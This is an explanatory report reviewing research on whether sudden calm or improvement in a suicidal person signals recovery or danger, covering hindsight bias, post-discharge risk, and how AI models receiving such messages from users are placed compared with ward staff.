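# When a distressed user suddenly seems better: recovery or warning sign?

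## What is being asked when a distressed person suddenly seems better?

In the care of suicidal people, sudden improvement means a marked lift in mood, or a new calm, that appears within hours or days in someone who had been distressed. Mittal, Brown and Shorter (2009), in *Are Patients With Depression at Heightened Risk of Suicide*, trace doctors' distrust of it to 1812, when the American physician Benjamin Rush described three patients who killed themselves soon after leaving hospital, while friends were congratulating them on their recovery. HealthLink BC, a Canadian health-information service, lists "sudden cheerfulness and contentment" after depression as a warning sign, explaining that the person may have decided on a plan to die. But treatment, sleep and time should also bring improvement, and most people who improve are recovering.

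Only families and hospital staff used to face this question. It now also comes up in conversations with AI models, because many people confide in them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have chats containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

### One sentence in three settings

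Imagine a user who writes to an assistant in despair most evenings for three weeks. They say that their nights are bad, that they have no real future, and that their family would manage better without them. Then one evening they write, "I feel at peace now, everything is sorted."

- In version A the user names a cause. A new treatment has begun to work, and the user has slept properly for the first time in a month.
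- In version B the user gives no cause, but mentions giving away a guitar and some books, and has been saying goodbye to people.
- In version C there was no despair. The user spent the three weeks asking about a house move and then wrote the same sentence.

The words are identical each time, and "sorted" is an awkward word. It fits a removal van, a course of treatment, or a will.

A sudden improvement can be interpreted in at least six ways. The simplest is real recovery, which can be quick. The psychiatrist Robert Simon notes in *Sudden Improvement in High-Risk Suicidal Patients* (2011) that medicines for anxiety and sleep can work within minutes or hours, and that one good night's sleep can visibly change a patient's condition. Version A more or less describes this kind of recovery.

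Sudden improvement frightens people when they read it as relief after a decision. On this account, the person was tormented by wavering between living and dying, and the torment ended when they resolved to end their life. Their calm is sincere, but it is a warning sign.

In feigned improvement, a person pretends to be recovering in order to end supervision or questions. On a ward, the goal is discharge. A chatbot user has less to escape, but may still want to avoid repeated helpline messages, an alert to a parent, or the prospect that a conversation will lead to something worse. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, and 21.3% had turned to it partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him during a hospital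 stay, a situation that gives a person a motive to sound better than they are.

Hypomania can also be mistaken for recovery. It is a period of raised mood, energy and confidence that occurs in bipolar disorder and is milder than mania. Mittal, Brown and Shorter describe an earlier report of two patients who seemed to recover from depression early in treatment and died by suicide soon afterwards. Both had gone through a short hypomanic spell, and the danger came when they dropped back into depression. An assistant that checked a cheerful user only for a decision to die could miss this danger. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI places mania and suicide in separate areas of its safety work, but a user who swings from despair to elation belongs in both.

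Intoxication can also make a distressed person feel better for an hour, but relief that comes from drinking is little reassurance. In *A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts*, Bagge, Littlefield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 349 adults in hospital after a suicide attempt and compared the six hours before it with the same six hours of the previous day. Drinking was one of the things that were more common in the hours before the attempt.

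The last possibility is that the person is having an ordinary good day. Despair lets up at times, and a person may say they feel better without having recovered or decided anything.

These readings overlap. A user can be drunk and also have decided on suicide, or be truly better this week and still in danger next month. The assistant therefore has to ask both which reading is right and how much danger remains. People who seem to agree that sudden improvement "can be a warning sign" often have quite different levels of danger in mind.

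### Three claims about danger

On an invented scale of danger, an ordinary user is at 1, and the user in the example was at 10 during the weeks of despair. Someone who took the peaceful message at face value would put the user back near 1, but three rival claims contradict that.

| Claim | Danger after the message | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened danger: sudden improvement raises danger above its earlier level | Above 10 | Treat the calm message as more urgent than the despairing ones |
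| False reassurance: sudden improvement lowers danger, but by less than it appears to | Between 1 and 10 | Welcome the change and keep the earlier weeks in view |
| No signal: sudden improvement says nothing either way | Still 10 | Go on with whatever care the despair already called for |

The traditional claim is that a depressed person is in more danger when they start to improve. The American Psychiatric Association cautiously states in its practice guideline that suicide risk may rise early on, as depressive symptoms begin to lift. The usual explanation is that patients regain energy before they regain hope. Mittal, Brown and Shorter searched two large research databases and a set of textbooks, and found no study that tracked suicide, or suicidal thoughts and behaviour, as patients recovered from depression. They also asked half a dozen experts, who all believed the claim but could not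 point to any data. They concluded that it is a plausible but unproven clinical hunch.

False reassurance requires far fewer assumptions, because nothing sinister has to lie behind the improvement. The danger has fallen, but an observer who sees a smile assumes that it has fallen further than it has. Simon writes that a patient who improves rapidly after admission has often gone from acute high risk back to chronic high risk, and so still needs careful plans for life after discharge.

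If a change in tone carries no information, as the no-signal claim holds, then the user is in as much danger as the day before, when things were bad. The claim is easy to mistake for "nothing to worry about", but an assistant that accepted it would have no reason to become more or less worried when the calm message arrived.

All three concern averages, which is one source of the confusion. Suppose that 100 users with the same history send the same peaceful message. Ninety-five are recovering and now stand at 3 on the invented scale, while five have decided to die and stand at 80. The average is a little under 7, down from 10, so the improvement is good news for the group as a whole, though less good than it looks. But the five are at their highest risk. A clinician who has lost one of them will remember it for life. Mittal, Brown and Shorter suspect that this is how the heightened-danger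 claim became accepted, because deaths during an apparent recovery are shocking, and shocking cases seem more common than they are. Such deaths show that a calm person can still be in danger, but not that calm raises the danger.

The choice among the claims matters most when three weeks of despair end in "I feel at peace now," with no cause given and no farewell. The heightened-danger claim then calls for an urgent reply, the false-reassurance claim for a warm reply that includes a question, and the no-signal claim for the same watchfulness as last night. The choice matters less in version B, where the goodbyes and gifts justify alarm whichever claim is right. None of the claims applies to version C, because the person was not distressed to begin with, and a worried reply would baffle them.

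### Warning signs and risk factors

A risk factor marks a person as more likely than others to die by suicide over months or years. A warning sign is a change that signals danger within minutes, hours or days. *Warning signs for suicide* (Rudd, Berman and colleagues, 2006) explains this distinction and lists warning signs that a working group of the American Association of Suicidology agreed on. *Suicide Prevention in Youth*, a review of research on adolescents, describes the distinction as the difference between knowing who is at risk and knowing when they are at risk.

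Figures on US veterans show that a feature can predict suicide differently over a month than over a year. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* covers about 269,000 clinical evaluations and reports hazard ratios, meaning how many times higher the rate of suicide was when a feature was present than when it was absent. An earlier suicide attempt, the textbook risk factor, had a ratio of 1.42 for death within a year. Its ratio for death within 30 days was 0.88, too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Direct preparations for suicide had a higher ratio over 30 days (4.50) than over the year (2.85). The 30-day figures are rough because only 144 of the evaluations preceded a death within that time, but the pattern fits the distinction between short-term and longer-term risk.

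Bagge and colleagues found something similar for attempts, rather than deaths, by comparing the same people at different times. Everyone in their sample was already at high risk, so they could focus on the timing of an attempt, or in their phrase, "Why today?" Preparing one's affairs for after death, for instance by paying off bills, giving away possessions or rewriting a will, had an odds ratio of about 36 in the hours before an attempt, roughly ten times that of the other signs, though the margin of error was very wide. Only 10% of the patients had made such preparations, so the absence of preparations proves little.

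This is what makes version B alarming. However, Bagge and colleagues counted these acts only when the person did them with suicide in mind. An assistant that sees someone give away a guitar has to guess why, since people also give away guitars when they move house.

Sudden improvement has the form of a warning sign because it is a recent change that can be dated, but published lists disagree about whether it signals danger. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Depression and Suicide* includes sudden cheerfulness after depression. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's list, reproduced in Penn State PRO Wellness's *Suicide risk factors and warning signs*, includes "Relief/Sudden Improvement". But *Warning Signs of Suicide* (2023), a fact sheet for clinicians from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center (SPRC), includes saying goodbye and giving away prized possessions but not calm or cheerfulness.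 The lists also blur the distinction between risk factors and warning signs. HealthLink BC counts a previous attempt and a diagnosis of depression as warning signs, though neither would show that a person's state had changed since the night before.

Counting warning signs among people who died by suicide will not settle whether sudden improvement means recovery or danger, because a sign that many people show before death may be just as common among people who recover. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Age-specific profiles of suicide warning signs among Korean suicide decedents, 2013–2020*, used police records that include "elevated mood" as a sign, but the records cover only people who died by suicide, and the coders' definition included agitation as well as good spirits.

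### What a ward can check and an assistant cannot

Ward staff can check a patient's account of feeling better against what they see, such as whether the patient is eating, sleeping and joining in. They can also ring a relative and check the patient's file for any past suicide attempts, and they will see the patient again the next morning.

In *Exploring the Objective Signs of Imminent Suicide Risk in Psychiatric In-patients*, Shimazaki, Utagawa and colleagues (2022) reviewed the last 14 days of records for 18 people who died by suicide while patients of one Japanese psychiatric hospital. Eleven of the 18 had neither spoken of suicide nor shown any suicidal behaviour in that time. The signs that were present came from the patient's own conduct, conversations with staff, reactions to treatment, reports from the family, and comparisons between different sets of notes. One patient seemed to the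 doctor to be getting better while complaining of anxiety to the nurses, a discrepancy that only someone who read both sets of notes could have noticed.

An assistant is in the position of that doctor. Its only source of information is what the user chooses to share. It can't see an untouched meal or a packed bag, it has no information about a past attempt unless the user has mentioned it, and it usually can't find out what happens after the user closes the window. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional OpenAI feature that fills part of this gap. An adult user names a friend or relative, and if automated systems flag a serious safety concern and human reviewers agree, that person receives a short message suggesting that they check in. The message leaves out the content of the chats. It may prompt someone to visit, but it doesn't give the model the contact's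 own view of how the user has been, which a nurse can get by telephoning a relative.

Observation on a ward is also fallible. Shimazaki and colleagues found cases in which nurses recorded many complaints while doctors judged the patient stable, and in which a family's warning went undiscussed. One patient became strikingly lively after a session of electroconvulsive therapy. The three experienced professionals who reviewed the records interpreted this liveliness differently, even though they knew the patient had died.

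An AI assistant may also have information that ward staff lack. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Revised Suicide Crisis Inventory (SCI‐2) in Germany* cites a pooled estimate that 50–60% of people with suicidal thoughts do not disclose them to clinicians, often because they fear the consequences. Some may tell a chatbot instead. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person, although 71.3% of the sample were in therapy or on psychiatric medication at the time. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, heard from 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis. About a third feared that other people would judge them, and about a third had no professional or friend within reach at that moment. The assistant's constant availability matters too, because a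 user can report a change in mood when it happens, even at two in the morning.

The assistant may therefore hold the only account of the bad weeks. According to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, roughly one in five American adolescents and young adults have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and most of them have told nobody. Friends who meet such a person on the peaceful evening see someone in good form, but the assistant has three weeks of evidence that this is a change.

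It is uncertain how candid users are when they provide that evidence. Varadarajan and colleagues and Ajmani and colleagues both recruited people who had already chosen to confide in AI, so neither survey can show that people in general tell a chatbot more than they tell a doctor. The evidence also helps only if the model still has it when the calm message arrives, and some users in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey complained that ChatGPT forgot what they had told it. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI accepts that earlier distress can change the meaning of a later message that looks ordinary. In rare high-risk cases, it now carries short, temporary notes called safety summaries from one chat to another. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows,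 even though longer conversations contain more of the user's history.

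## Do people often seem calmer in the days before a suicide?

Most of the evidence about the last days before a suicide comes from people who were in contact with the person. Some studies draw on hospital notes or question therapists. Others, called psychological autopsies, reconstruct the person's last weeks from records and interviews with relatives. People who survive an attempt can describe their own state of mind, but they may have felt different from people who died, so evidence about attempts has to be kept separate from evidence about deaths.

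### Reports of calm

Keith-Spiegel and Spiegel (1967), in *Affective states of patients immediately preceding suicide*, noted that many suicidal patients had killed themselves soon after hospitals released them as "markedly improved". They compared 61 patients of a psychiatric facility who had died by suicide with a control group. In their last 24 hours, the patients who died by suicide were more often described as "calm" than the controls were.

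This report deserves attention despite its age because few reports of calm before suicide include a comparison group. But we can't tell how common calm was from the difference between the two groups, which could be, for example, 20% against 10% or 80% against 60%. Alcohol or drugs may also have produced some of the calm, and psychiatric patients may not behave like people who have never been in hospital.

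*Suicide and Other Unexpected Deaths Among Psychiatric In-Patients* describes a similar experience among staff in Bristol. Morgan and Priest matched coroners' records with hospital registers and identified 27 suicides over 30 months. In 20 of them, staff had not fully recognised the risk. Morgan and Priest name "misleading clinical improvement" as an important hazard, along with patients' alienation from the people treating them.

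The clearest count comes from a Dutch study, *Gender differences in suicide-related communication of young suicide victims* (Balt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2021), which analysed interviews with the parents, and sometimes the friends, of 35 people under 20 who had died by suicide in 2017. Thirteen of the 35 (37%), seven boys and six girls, had seemed more "relaxed" or "happy" than before. The change began between one day and several weeks before the death, but mostly in the last few days. One parent recalled that their daughter "hadn't looked that good in years" when they came home and found her lively and freshly washed, with colour in her cheeks.

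Most of the 35 had also been sad, tired or withdrawn in their last months, so the upswing stood out. It is close to the sudden improvement this report is about, although it developed over several weeks.

*Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide* (Hofmann and Wagner, 2023) found the same thing in adults, through interviews with 15 women in Germany who had each lost a father, brother, partner or son to suicide in the past year. The men had often seemed more relaxed and in better spirits in their last days. Many had tidied, cleaned or given things away, and their families took this for recovery. When one man suddenly cleaned his car and the basement, which he would never normally do, his relatives thought, "great, he's feeling better now."

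Thirteen of the 15 women had noticed some kind of change in the men, but Hofmann and Wagner do not say how many of the men were in a better mood. The changes included giving up a job without warning, talking about death and sleeping badly. Most of the relatives also described withdrawal, irritability and worsening mental health.

*Signs of current suicidality in men*, a 2017 review by Hunt, Wilson and colleagues, provides only thin evidence that men are often in a better mood shortly before suicide. Hofmann and Wagner cite it for that claim. The review gathered 12 studies of signs that appear within four weeks of suicidal thoughts, an attempt or a death. Its evidence of better mood before death comes from interviews about ten young Norwegian men, and the people who knew them also described agitation and desperation.

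The review has more evidence on suicide attempts. It includes interviews with 60 prisoners and, in a separate study, with 35 men who had attempted suicide and some of their relatives and friends. Calm and anger appear as signs in both studies. The prisoners were describing themselves, so at least some of the calm before an attempt is not just an observer's impression.

### Reports of desperation and fear

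Other studies describe people as much more agitated before a suicide. Hendin, Maltsberger and Szanto, in *The Role of Intense Affective States in Signaling a Suicide Crisis*, asked therapists about 36 patients who had died by suicide during treatment and 26 of the therapists' other patients, who were depressed but not suicidal. The therapists rated how intensely each patient had felt nine emotions. The groups differed most in desperation, which was intense in 30 of the 36 patients who died (83%) and in none of the other 26.

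The difference is striking, even between groups this small. But all nine emotions on the scale were painful ones, such as rage, guilt and loneliness, so a therapist could not use it to record that a patient had been desperate for a month and then calm on the last afternoon. The study is good evidence that desperation often precedes suicide, but it doesn't show whether calm sometimes follows the desperation.

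Evidence about attempts has a similar gap. Researchers gave a questionnaire on 80 possible warning signs to 476 psychiatric inpatients who had attempted suicide, and to 120 friends, relatives and carers. More than 80% of each group reported hopelessness, anxiousness and unbearable pain. The questions covered the minutes, hours or days before the attempt, so one person could report both anxiety on Monday and calm on Wednesday. The high figures for anxiety therefore don't imply that calm was rare.

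Bagge and colleagues looked at a narrower window, comparing the six hours before an attempt with the same hours a day earlier. Patients rated their thoughts and feelings for each hour. Before the attempt, they reported feeling more empty, hostile and scared, and were more likely to feel that they were a burden and had no reason to live. Calm was not among the nine signs that differed between the two days.

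This study is the best evidence against a general rule that people grow calm before they act, because it compares patients with themselves. But an average rise in fear can hide a minority whose fear fell. The design can detect a change overnight, but it would miss a calm that set in earlier, such as two days before the attempt, because that calm would be present in both six-hour windows.

*Imminent and Short-Term Risk of Death by Suicide* (2022) followed 7,000 psychiatric inpatients, of whom 101 (1.4%) died by suicide within a year. Norwegian clinicians rated the patients on admission, before anyone knew who would die, so hindsight could not influence the ratings. Only severely depressed mood predicted death in the first week, with a hazard ratio of 7.3. The confidence interval was wide (1.4 to 37.1), presumably because very few patients died so soon. Suicidal thoughts became a predictor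 at two weeks, and a recent attempt at one month.

This result is weaker evidence against a calm before suicide than it first appears, because the clinicians rated mood at admission, which could be days before the death. A patient who arrived in despair on Monday, seemed peaceful on Thursday and died on Friday would count as severely depressed. The result shows that the patients most depressed at admission were at the greatest risk of suicide within the week, but not what their mood was on the last day.

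### How hindsight shapes the reports

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see earlier events as pointing to an outcome once we know what it was. A bereaved parent will go over the last weekend many times. If the child was miserable, that seems to explain the death, and if the child was cheerful, that seems like a clue everyone missed. The parent is more likely to forget a day when nothing stood out.

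For the last months of life, Balt and colleagues counted any behaviour that relatives saw as a signal of suicide, "in retrospect or at the time", so a cheerful evening could enter the data because of what happened afterwards. The interviews took place in 2019, about two years after the deaths. Some parents suggested that the upswing meant their child had made a final decision. This explanation is widely taught, and they may have come across it while trying to make sense of the death. Balt and colleagues say that conclusive evidence is lacking.

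The phrase "misleading clinical improvement" has the same flaw, because a doctor can apply it only after a patient has died. When another patient improves in the same way and lives, the doctor records it simply as an improvement.

Studies from South Korea show that people can notice a change without recognising what it means. In *Psychiatric and Psychosocial Factors of Suicide Decedents and Survivor of Suicide Loss*, most of the people who died had shown a warning sign, but only a fifth of the bereaved had recognised one. The number of signs reported also depends on who is asked. In *Suicide warning signs that are challenging to recognize*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024) interviewed the parents of 36 adolescents who had died by suicide and found warning signs in 29 cases (80.6%). In teachers' reports on a different group of pupils who had died, the figure was about 40%. Parents see more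 of their children than teachers do, but they also have more reason to search their memories. Lee and colleagues add that many of these signs look like ordinary depression, or like behaviour that is common in pupils with no suicidal thoughts.

Half of the parents in that study said their child had been happy with school life. Somebody can seem well before a suicide without having improved. A teenager who hid their distress for a year would seem cheerful in the last week too. When someone says in an interview that "he seemed fine", this suggests a late improvement only if he had seemed worse before.

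Hindsight can also exaggerate desperation. The therapists in Hendin and colleagues' study knew which of their patients had died, and may have remembered those patients as more desperate than they had seemed at the time. Bagge and colleagues' patients knew which of the two days had ended in an attempt. So the risk of hindsight bias is no reason to trust the reports of agitation over the reports of calm. Hunt and colleagues argue more broadly that most research on signs of suicide reflects how observers interpret men's behaviour rather than how suicidal men behave.

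### The people who brightened and lived

A larger problem, even if every memory is accurate, is that Balt and colleagues studied only young people who died, as psychological autopsies usually do. Nobody interviewed the parents of similarly distressed teenagers who had a good day and were alive a month later, and those parents would have had no reason to remember that day.

Without that group, we can infer almost nothing about danger from the figure of 13 in 35. We need the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a sign appears before a suicide than when no suicide follows. The table treats the Dutch figure of 37% as exact and pairs it with three invented figures for how many equally distressed young people brighten over the same length of time and live.

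| Share who brightened among those who lived | Likelihood ratio | What an upswing would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | Danger has risen, as the heightened-danger claim holds |
| 37% | 1 | Danger is unchanged, as the no-signal claim holds |
| 60% | 0.6 | Danger has fallen, though not to nothing, as the false-reassurance claim holds |

The 13 young people in the study would support any of the three claims about danger, depending on a number the study did not collect. One way to get that number is to follow improving patients over time.

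Chance alone could also produce many upswings. If distressed teenagers had one visibly good day a month on average, falling at random, about 38% of them would have at least one in any given fortnight, which is almost exactly the Dutch figure. But some of the upswings may have lasted longer than a day, and most came shortly before the death, whereas random good days would be spread evenly. That clustering is the best reason to think that the Dutch pattern is real, though it may partly reflect memory, because families remember the last few days most vividly.

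Keith-Spiegel and Spiegel had a comparison group, and their result supports the claim that patients who seem calmer are in greater danger. How strongly it supports that claim depends largely on who the controls were. Patients about to go home might well be calmer than the average patient, and suicides also occur around discharge, so the timing of discharge could explain the link. A fair test would match each patient who died with one at the same stage of treatment who was equally distressed a week earlier, and would use notes that staff wrote before the death.

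### Calm and agitation together

The two sets of findings can both be true, because some people may become calm in the days before a suicide and others may not. The Dutch figures are consistent with this, since 22 of the 35 young people had no reported upswing.

One person may also feel both at different hours. Shimazaki and colleagues found that one Japanese inpatient with depression alternated between gleeful and gloomy remarks within a single day. Another patient had talked about suicide earlier but, in their last four days, did not mention wanting to die. A visitor's impression of either patient would have depended on the timing of the visit.

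Such mixtures are probably fairly common. If 37% of people who die by suicide have an upswing and 83% are intensely desperate, the figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have had both. The 20% is only an illustration, because the percentages come from very different groups, Dutch teenagers and patients in therapy. But the overlap could disappear only if one or both percentages were too high.

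Different observers may also see different sides of the same person. Relatives mostly see behaviour, such as washing the car or eating well. Therapists hear about feelings, and people who survive an attempt can report feelings they showed no one. A man might cheerfully wash his car while in despair. Counting how often people seem better before a suicide cannot show whether such cheerfulness is real relief or a performance.

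### How often is an upswing seen?

The lowest figures come from official records in South Korea. In *Linking suicide and social determinants of health in South Korea*, Zhu, Nam and colleagues (2022) analysed 23,668 suicides that trained investigators had coded for warning signs. The investigators recorded raised mood, which the researchers call "hypomania", in fewer than 3.3% of people in every occupation except illegal businesses, where the figure was 5.5%. Signs of depression were far more common, recorded in 76% of women and 62% of men.

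These figures probably understate how often people seem calmer. The investigators were looking for unusual elation, so they would not have counted someone who had merely become peaceful. They also relied on what witnesses happened to mention, whereas the Dutch interviews lasted two to three hours. But Ahn and Kim, who used Korean police records with a similar code, point out that the records do not show when the signs appeared. Some of the raised moods may have come long before the death.

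Age accounts for part of the gap between the two countries. Ahn and Kim found that the odds of a recorded elevated mood were 2.8 times as high in people under 20 as in people over 64, so a figure from Dutch teenagers may be too high for adults. But that age difference cannot explain a gap of more than tenfold. Most of the gap must come from what the researchers counted and how thoroughly they looked.

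The best available estimates therefore range from about 3% to about 37% of people who die by suicide. The upper figure is also uncertain, because a sample of 35 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 54%. No comparable figure exists for the German men, whose relatives mentioned better moods "often", or for the patients in Bristol. An observer who watched only for sudden improvement would miss nearly two-thirds of the young people who died if the Dutch figure is right, and almost everyone if the Korean figure is nearer the truth.

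## Does rapid improvement predict suicide or lasting recovery?

Following people forward from the time they improve is a fairer test than looking back after a death. Doctors had taught the link between recovery and suicide for about two centuries before such evidence began to appear.

### How the belief took hold

In *Are Patients With Depression at Heightened Risk of Suicide*, Mittal, Brown and Shorter quote the doctors who shaped the belief that recovery can be dangerous. Rush, who in 1812 described three deaths soon after discharge, also warned that patients might use "a certain cunning" to talk sensibly for a while and win an early release. That warning is about feigned improvement, so it doesn't show whether real recovery is dangerous.

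The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin made a much stronger claim in 1896. He wrote that patients are "most dangerous to themselves" when they have regained some of their activity but their mood is still low, even though they look far better than they did at their worst. His example was a man with quite a minor depression who became conspicuously cheerful, then killed himself a few days before he was due to go home.

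Eugen Bleuler, a professor of psychiatry in Zurich, agreed in 1916 but added that staff begin to relax their supervision during recovery, when the patient has more energy and the suicidal drive still returns at times. If relaxed supervision is the main problem, more patients on a ward could kill themselves during recovery even though they were less suicidal than before.

Mittal, Brown and Shorter also count J. Barfield Adams, writing in 1915, among those who held this idea. But the sentence they quote from him places the danger in "the early stages of melancholia", not at the end of the illness. By 2003 the idea was in the American Psychiatric Association's guideline, which attributes it to "clinical observations". None of the older passages includes a comparison group.

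### Treatment dates as a stand-in for recovery

Mittal, Brown and Shorter could find no study that tracked suicide by stage of recovery, so they turned to studies that tracked it by time since treatment began. Depressed people often begin to improve in the first weeks of treatment. If early recovery is dangerous, suicide should be more common in those weeks.

The results conflict. Copas and colleagues examined 29 patients who had died by suicide during treatment for depression, and found a slight tendency for risk to be higher near the beginning and end of treatment. Jick and colleagues studied 555 cases of suicidal behaviour in people on antidepressants, and found that both non-fatal behaviour and suicide were more common in the first month, especially the first nine days.

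Larger studies found no such rise. Among 65,103 patients with antidepressant prescriptions, suicide was no more common in the first month than in later months, and attempts peaked in the month before treatment began. A second study of more than 100,000 patients by the same group found that attempts followed this pattern whether people started medication or psychotherapy. Among 226,866 veterans with depression, attempts were also more frequent before treatment than after it.

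Mittal, Brown and Shorter conclude that these studies give the belief no consistent support and "if anything, they refute it". The claim that the studies refute it goes too far. A suicide attempt is often the reason a person gets treatment, so attempts will cluster just before treatment whatever happens during recovery. Studies of treated patients cannot show the same peak in deaths, because they exclude anyone who died before starting treatment.

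Being in the early weeks of treatment is also weak evidence that a patient is improving. Antidepressants usually take longer than nine days to work, and Jick and colleagues thought this delay was the most likely explanation for their result. Many of the people who harmed themselves in that period were probably still as depressed as when they first saw the doctor. Mittal, Brown and Shorter accept that early treatment is "far from a reliable proxy for improvement", so these studies don't settle any of the three claims about danger.

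### The hospital study that found more deaths

The strongest evidence for the heightened-danger claim comes from Rufino, Beyene and colleagues (2022), in *A false sense of security*. They studied 2,970 adults admitted to a psychiatric hospital that keeps patients for longer than usual. A statistical method called trajectory modelling, which sorts people by the shape of their scores over time, produced four patterns of suicidal ideation:

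- Nonresponders had high ideation throughout their stay.
- Responders improved steadily.
- Resolvers improved rapidly.
- The remaining patients never had significant ideation.

After discharge, the resolvers were more likely to die by suicide than any other group, even though they had improved significantly on every clinical measure between admission and discharge.

The most useful comparison is between resolvers and nonresponders, because nonresponders show roughly what happens when suicidal thoughts do not lift. Resolvers died at a higher rate than nonresponders. Their rate should have been lower if improvement reduced the danger, or similar if improvement was unrelated to it.

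One other possible explanation is chance. Suicide is uncommon even among psychiatric inpatients. In the Norwegian study of 7,000 inpatients described earlier, 1.4% died by suicide within a year. At that rate, about 42 of 2,970 patients would die by suicide. With so few deaths split among four groups, differences between the groups can easily arise by chance. Suppose two groups of equal size had 14 deaths and 9 deaths. Even if both groups faced the same risk, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 40% of the time.

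The resolvers may also have started out in a worse state. Suicidal ideation can fall steeply only from a high starting point, and a person's worst moments can predict later danger better than their present mood does. In *Long-term suicidal ideation profiles in late-life depression*, Galfalvy, Szücs and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the worst suicidal ideation older adults had ever had predicted fatal and near-fatal attempts. On this view, the resolvers were in danger because their crises had been so severe, and the speed of their recovery didn't add to the risk. But nonresponders had high ideation too, so this explanation works only if the resolvers' crises had been even more severe.

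Feigned improvement is harder to dismiss, because a patient who was pretending would show falling scores for suicidal thoughts and on other clinical measures, just as resolvers did. A few such patients could raise the death rate of the whole group, even if most of the others were truly recovering. The warning would still be useful to staff, but it would apply to reported improvement rather than actual recovery.

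The last explanation extends Bleuler's point about relaxed supervision to the period after discharge. Patients who improve quickly may go home sooner and with lighter follow-up, while staff arrange closer care for those who are still suicidal. Rufino and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they advise treatment teams to plan more carefully for life after discharge. If this explanation is right, rapid improvement is dangerous mainly because other people respond to it by providing less care and supervision.

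Data from a single hospital cannot settle whether rapid improvement predicts suicide, and the same group's later work is not a replication. *Val/Met BDNF as a genetic risk for a false sense of security* (2024) examined 710 inpatients for genetic variants that might be linked to a faster fall in suicidal ideation, but it assumed that a faster fall was connected with suicide.

### Leaving hospital is dangerous in itself

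The period after psychiatric discharge is dangerous for all patients, and any interpretation of a death during it has to account for that. Van Gelderen, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, cite a pooled suicide rate of 3,000 per 100,000 person-years in the first week and 2,000 in the first month. These annual rates are equivalent to roughly one suicide per 1,700 patients during the first week and one per 600 during the first month.

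In the first three months after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, the suicide rate is about 100 times the global average, and about 200 times for people admitted because of suicidal thoughts or attempts, according to *Beyond risk*, a paper on hospital care for suicidal people. *Variations in Suicide Risk and Risk Factors After Hospitalization for Depression* covered every hospital stay for depression in Finland from 1996 to 2017 and found that the risk was highest in the first days at home, then dropped steeply. *Patients With Depression Face Highest Risk for Suicide*, a news report on that research, reports 1,976 suicides among more than 91,000 patients, each followed for up to two years.

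People who enter a psychiatric hospital are already far more likely than others to die by suicide, so these figures are not clear support for the heightened-danger claim, even though hospitals generally discharge people who have improved. *Discharge from mental health service admissions as a short-term causal risk factor* partly addresses this problem by comparing the time of each person's death with five randomly chosen times in the same person's life. The rate of suicide was about 5.5 times as high within 14 days of a discharge as at other times, and 6.3 times as high in the first week.

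Fixed traits such as sex or childhood experience cannot explain that difference, because they are the same on every date. The crisis that led to the admission could still explain some of it, and so could the discharge itself. Discharged patients lose the structure of the ward and their contact with staff, and may then wait for an outpatient appointment. These losses would be dangerous even to someone who had not improved.

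One analysis suggests that improvement isn't the main cause of suicide after discharge. In that analysis, cited by van Gelderen and colleagues, the odds of suicide were 2.4 times as high after an unplanned discharge, such as when a patient left against medical advice. If improvement were the main cause, the odds should have been higher after planned discharges of patients who were doing well.

Pirkola, Sohlman and Wahlbeck (2005), in *The characteristics of suicides within a week of discharge after psychiatric hospitalisation*, linked all 22,717 suicides in Finland between 1980 and 2001 to hospital records. They found that 1,407 people had died within a week of leaving a psychiatric hospital. For the more recent cases, the records included ratings of how well the person was functioning at admission and at discharge. People who died within the week had gained only 3 points on average, compared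 with 16 for former patients who died later, and had lower scores at discharge (42 compared with 57).

Most of the patients who died soonest had recovered poorly, which counts against the idea that patients are in the greatest danger just after a marked improvement. Pirkola and colleagues suspect that some of these patients went home too early. However, the people who died later had improved a good deal, which would fit Rufino and colleagues' result. Without figures for patients who survived, we can't tell from either average whether improvement raised or lowered the risk.

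### Large swings in suicidal thoughts

All of these studies measure improvement over a whole hospital stay. A user who becomes peaceful overnight has changed much faster, which only frequent questions can capture. *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking* (Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2021) followed 83 adults in a Boston psychiatric unit. Phones prompted the patients four to six times a day to rate their desire to kill themselves, their intention to do so and their ability to resist the urge. Stays averaged about a week. Nine patients attempted suicide in the month after discharge.

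Wang and colleagues then built three statistical models to predict those attempts. The first used only a questionnaire from admission, the second used each patient's average ratings, and the third also used the size, speed and frequency of changes between ratings. They compared the models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who later attempted suicide than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

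| What the model used | AUC | AUC once unanswered prompts were added |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire at admission | 0.71 | Not tested |
| Average ratings during the stay | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Changes between ratings | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The strongest predictors in the third model were abrupt shifts from one rating to the next. The measure counts shifts in both directions, so this result does not clearly support the heightened-danger claim. A patient whose wish to die repeatedly rose and fell would score higher than one who improved steadily and stayed well. The result suggests that a calm evening is less reassuring when the patient has had many ups and downs.

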